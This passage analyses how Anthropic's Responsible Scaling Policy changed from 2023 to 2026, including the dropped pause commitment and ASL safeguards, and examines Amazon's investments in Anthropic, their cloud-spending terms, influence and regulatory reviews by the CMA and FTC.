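Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more serious, because a test that does not bring out a model's full ability can fail to give a warning. The missing margin undermines the testing rule itself, since the fourfold interval between tests is safe only if the warning comes early enough.

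The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), dropped the sixfold figure because Anthropic did not think the science was good enough to support a specific number. It lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Passing the autonomy test no longer meant by itself that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, and now led only to further testing and faster preparation. The rules became stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was well short of each dangerous threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough.

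Anthropic kept the pause but narrowed it. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. It would pause training if a new model became as capable as one that already required ASL-3 security and the company still did not have that security in place.

Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could give a novice significant help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established this. The safeguards tightened protection of the model's weights and added programs that screened conversations for such help. This is the best evidence that the policy affected Anthropic's behaviour, because the company knew it would need these safeguards to release a more capable model and had them ready in time to avoid a pause.

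Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet eight days earlier. The 2024 standard covered theft by employees, except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The May 2025 revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees were capable of such a theft, and that large numbers of people were more likely to gain dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it. The explanation is plausible, but relaxing the standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

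Anthropic said in its 2023 announcement that it would write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3, but it only partly did so. In March 2025 it withdrew the general promise to define each level in advance because, it said, dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still named abilities that the company expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, including substantial help for a state weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, but left most details of the safeguards to a future update. Anthropic therefore had ASL-4 thresholds when it released Opus 4, but not the full set of safeguards. In 2026 it stopped listing required controls for future models because it had come to consider such lists too rigid.

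### Whether the pause survives

Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and did not restore it in the three updates that followed. The latest, version 3.3, dates from 26 May.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

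The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay as long as necessary while it keeps its lead.
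- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It must then match their precautions, and delay until it does.

Neither case covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The original pause also applied in such a race, and a promise to stop regardless of competitors matters most when they are unlikely to stop. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would make the world less safe, especially if a careless company took the lead. But it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it ruled out using competitors' dangerous models to justify its own. Anthropic can now weigh the risks that competitors already pose when it decides whether to go ahead, although the board and the Trust must approve the decision if that comparison plays a major role.

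In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and every three to six months it reports on the risks of its models. Outside reviewers must examine some of these reports, and since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to request a review and the duty to approve the reviewers. The public can learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than it could under version 1.0, but the company has dropped the rule that required it to act on a bad result.

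Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. He asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. The accusation is unfair in a narrow sense, because version 1.0 allowed the board to change the policy after consulting the Trust. But Anthropic had led readers to expect small changes and had described substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency, whereas competition from other AI companies was a foreseeable part of its business.

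The difference had practical consequences in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites an amendment to Anthropic's stock market filing, which shows that the company had decided it met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model met the threshold. In 2025, meeting the closest equivalent threshold would have required security that could stop theft by states. The current policy commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, extensive logging of its AI development and published reports, but not to a halt.

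On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Its shares rose by about 7%, so investors did not seem to mind a short delay. Since April, the policy had explicitly left Anthropic free to pause whenever it thought best. This pause ends when Anthropic is satisfied, whereas under version 1.0 outsiders could have checked a decision to end a pause against a published list of safeguards.

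In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argued for slowing down enough to develop AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China would allow. He wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a joint slowdown.

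## Amazon's investment of up to $4 billion

On 25 September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, more than two and a half times what Anthropic had raised until then. Six days earlier, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The money would help Anthropic build frontier models, and could also help it survive a pause. But Amazon sells the computing power used for training, so the deal made Anthropic depend on one company for much of its computing power as well as its capital.

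### The terms

Amazon would pay $1.25 billion at once, with an option to invest another $2.75 billion, according to NTD's *Amazon to Invest Up to $4 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* (2023). It would receive a minority stake, whose size neither company disclosed, and no seat on the board. The rest of the deal mostly concerned Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers in Amazon's data centres:

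- AWS became Anthropic's primary cloud provider for its most important work, including safety research and the development of future models.
- Anthropic would train and run future models on Trainium and Inferentia, chips that Amazon designs itself, and would help to develop later versions of them.
- Anthropic would offer current and future Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives businesses access to AI models from several developers.
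- Amazon's engineers could build Claude into Amazon's own products.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later reviewed the deal. Its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes the arrangements as non-exclusive, so Anthropic could also use Amazon's rivals. Anthropic was already using Google's cloud. *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF* (Meyer, 2023) pointed out that Anthropic had made Google its "preferred cloud provider" only about nine months earlier.

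In a quarterly filing, Amazon (2026) describes its early investments in Anthropic as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The CMA dates the two payments to September 2023 and March 2024, and confirms that both notes could convert into non-voting stock.

### How the money returned to Amazon

Anthropic needed the money for training. It was reportedly preparing a model called Claude Next that might be too demanding for even the fastest supercomputers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest up to $4B in generative AI developer Anthropic* (2023). Bedrock also offered Claude to businesses that already used AWS. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including those of Amazon's rivals, grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

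Amazon needed a strong model to sell. It had made Bedrock generally available only that September. A month later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecast that generative AI would bring AWS tens of billions of dollars in revenue over the next several years, Fortune (2023) reported. Amazon also gained a demanding customer for its chips, which compete with Nvidia's.

Much of the investment would come back to Amazon as sales of cloud services. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites press reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, the same amount as Amazon's maximum investment.

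FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which an AI company spends a cloud provider's investment on that provider's services. If Amazon lends Anthropic $1 billion and Anthropic spends it on AWS, Amazon has $1 billion in sales and still holds the note. Amazon must pay for the chips, buildings and electricity needed to provide those services, but it risks less than the headline figure suggests because it keeps the equipment. One cloud company in the FTC study, which staff did not name, wrote that if its AI partner defaulted, it could sell the computing capacity to others or use it itself.

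At least one of the companies said publicly that investments and cloud contracts were separate decisions made by different teams, but FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

### Influence without votes

Anthropic held that the deal left its governance unchanged, according to *Amazon Invests $4 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic for Advanced Foundation Models* (Crawford, 2023). The Trust kept its shares and its schedule for electing directors, and the new scaling policy stayed in force.

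Stein-Perlman was less sure, and worried in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Amazon and Google might own so much of the company that profit-motivated investors could easily reach the supermajority needed to change the Trust. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in May 2024 that neither company owned voting shares, so they could not elect directors and would not count towards a supermajority. Amazon's filings support him, since they describe the stock Amazon received from its notes as non-voting.

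An investor that also supplies a company's computers can influence it without a board seat, as OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider but had no seat on the board that fired Altman. It still joined the pressure campaign that brought him back, Time reported. Days after the firing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and legal rights to continue the work.

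Amodei told Time that Anthropic's deals were "worlds apart" from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which entitled Microsoft to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment. Anthropic also had two large cloud companies competing for its business, while OpenAI had one. These are fair distinctions, but Amazon had more rights than a passive lender. It could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and raise concerns with them. Anthropic also had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, early enough for Amazon to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*.

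Leaving Amazon would also become harder as Anthropic used more of Amazon's Trainium chips. Software written for Trainium does not run directly on other companies' chips, so Anthropic would have to rewrite part of its code. Amazon offers the chips only through its own cloud, so Anthropic could not use them elsewhere. Changing clouds can also be slow. FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began.

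Daniel Colson, head of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, described to Time how this pressure might work. Anthropic believes it must keep up with the best models, so it will keep needing money. If it runs short, its directors may feel obliged to accept a big technology company's terms. Amazon could exert this pressure without making threats, because Anthropic's managers would already know how much they stood to lose. For the first six months, Amazon could still decline to invest the remaining $2.75 billion.

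Israel also acknowledged that directors chosen by the Trust owe legal duties to stockholders, as other directors do. Amazon became a stockholder in early 2025, when it converted some of its notes. The board then had to weigh Amazon's financial interests, along with those of other investors, against the public's, even though Amazon had no vote.

Neither regulator reported a case in which Amazon had changed an Anthropic decision about safety. Both withheld some of what they learned to protect commercial confidentiality, so the lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that there was none.

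### Could Anthropic still pause?

The scaling policy required Anthropic to bind partners to comparable safety measures, and offering its models through Amazon's Bedrock service made Amazon one of those partners. Protections such as misuse detection therefore had to cover customers who might never deal with Anthropic directly. Training on AWS also meant keeping model weights in Amazon's data centres, where their security depended partly on Amazon. The companies did not disclose the relevant contract terms when they announced the deal, so outsiders could not check whether Amazon had accepted these obligations.

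Anthropic also had to be able to afford a pause in training. Its reported commitment to AWS averaged $800 million a year, slightly more than half of everything it had raised before the deal, and it would presumably still owe that money during a pause.

Some of the spending would still have been useful, however. Anthropic planned to keep selling its existing models during a pause, and the FTC staff found that AI developers could use their cloud commitments to run models for customers as well as to train new ones. Amazon's cash would also have helped. Anthropic could therefore probably have afforded a pause of a few months. A long one would have been much harder, because customers would have moved to competitors' newer models while the AWS commitment remained.

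### The payment that probably gave the Trust its majority

Amazon's money also had an effect that favoured the Trust. The Trust's right to a majority was due eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Known investments suggest that Amazon's second payment took the company past that figure:

| Investment | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All investors up to August 2023 | $1.55 billion | $1.55 billion |
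| Amazon, September 2023 | $1.25 billion | $2.80 billion |
| Google, agreed in October 2023 (maximum) | $2.00 billion | $4.80 billion |
| Amazon, March 2024 | $2.75 billion | $7.55 billion |

The table leaves out some smaller investors. Time reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion over the previous year. Adding that to the earlier $1.55 billion gives $8.55 billion, which is probably too high because the two figures overlap. Without Amazon's second payment, even this total would fall to $5.8 billion.

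The dates also fit, since the Trust gained the right to a majority in November 2024, eight months after the March payment. Neither company announced this connection, and $7 billion is a rounded figure, but the sums and the timing make it likely. The calculation assumes that convertible notes counted as money raised. If they did not, Anthropic could hardly have reached $6 billion by then.

The March payment seems to have brought the Trust's majority forward by months rather than years, since the further $4 billion investment Amazon announced in November 2024 would probably have taken Anthropic past the $6 billion threshold anyway. Without that threshold, the Trust would have waited until May 2027 for its majority. The earlier date made little practical difference, because the trustees did not fill a majority of the seats until April 2026.

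### The British and American inquiries

The CMA decided on 27 September 2024 not to take its investigation further. British merger law applied only if Amazon had gained at least "material influence" over Anthropic and the deal also met one of two size tests. The deal met neither test, because Anthropic's yearly British revenue did not exceed £70 million and the CMA did not find that the two companies together supplied 25% or more of any product or service in Britain.

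The deal was too small in Britain for the CMA to rule on, so the regulator did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It concluded that Google, another investor, did not. Amazon consistently denied having such influence. The CMA said that dependence on a supplier of computing power could create it in some circumstances, and that rights to consult and advise could contribute. News reports such as ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* called the outcome a clearance, although the CMA had not ruled on the deal.

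The FTC began its study in January 2024 by ordering the five companies in the three partnerships to provide information, and published the results a year later. Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers, reduce other developers' access to computing power, and give cloud companies confidential information that would help them build competing models. Amazon was developing its own models while it sold Claude.

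The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said in an FTC press release that the partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. The FTC's staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They anonymised much of their evidence, so many of the findings cannot be tied to Amazon. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

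### From $4 billion to $110 billion

The investment announced in November 2024 brought Amazon's total commitment to $8 billion, which it finished paying in late 2025. By the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and stock at about $74 billion.

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more. It bought $5 billion of non-voting stock immediately, and up to $20 billion more becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, though Anthropic can choose whether to draw on it. In return for the computing power, Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic's 2023 spending commitment roughly matched Amazon's maximum investment, but the new commitment is more than four times Amazon's new maximum. It averages about $11 billion a year, so a long pause could cost far more than in 2023.

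Amazon has also become less dependent on Anthropic. In early 2026, it invested $15 billion in OpenAI and agreed to invest another $35 billion under certain conditions. But its stake in Anthropic is still very valuable, which gives it a strong reason to want the company to succeed. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon's early notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on when it bought the notes. At November's offering price of $83 a share, each dollar Amazon lent was worth about $40 or $16, respectively.

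Anthropic projected in its filing that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing, or 23.8% if Amazon converted all its remaining notes. According to the filing, Amazon's non-voting Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares if Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.
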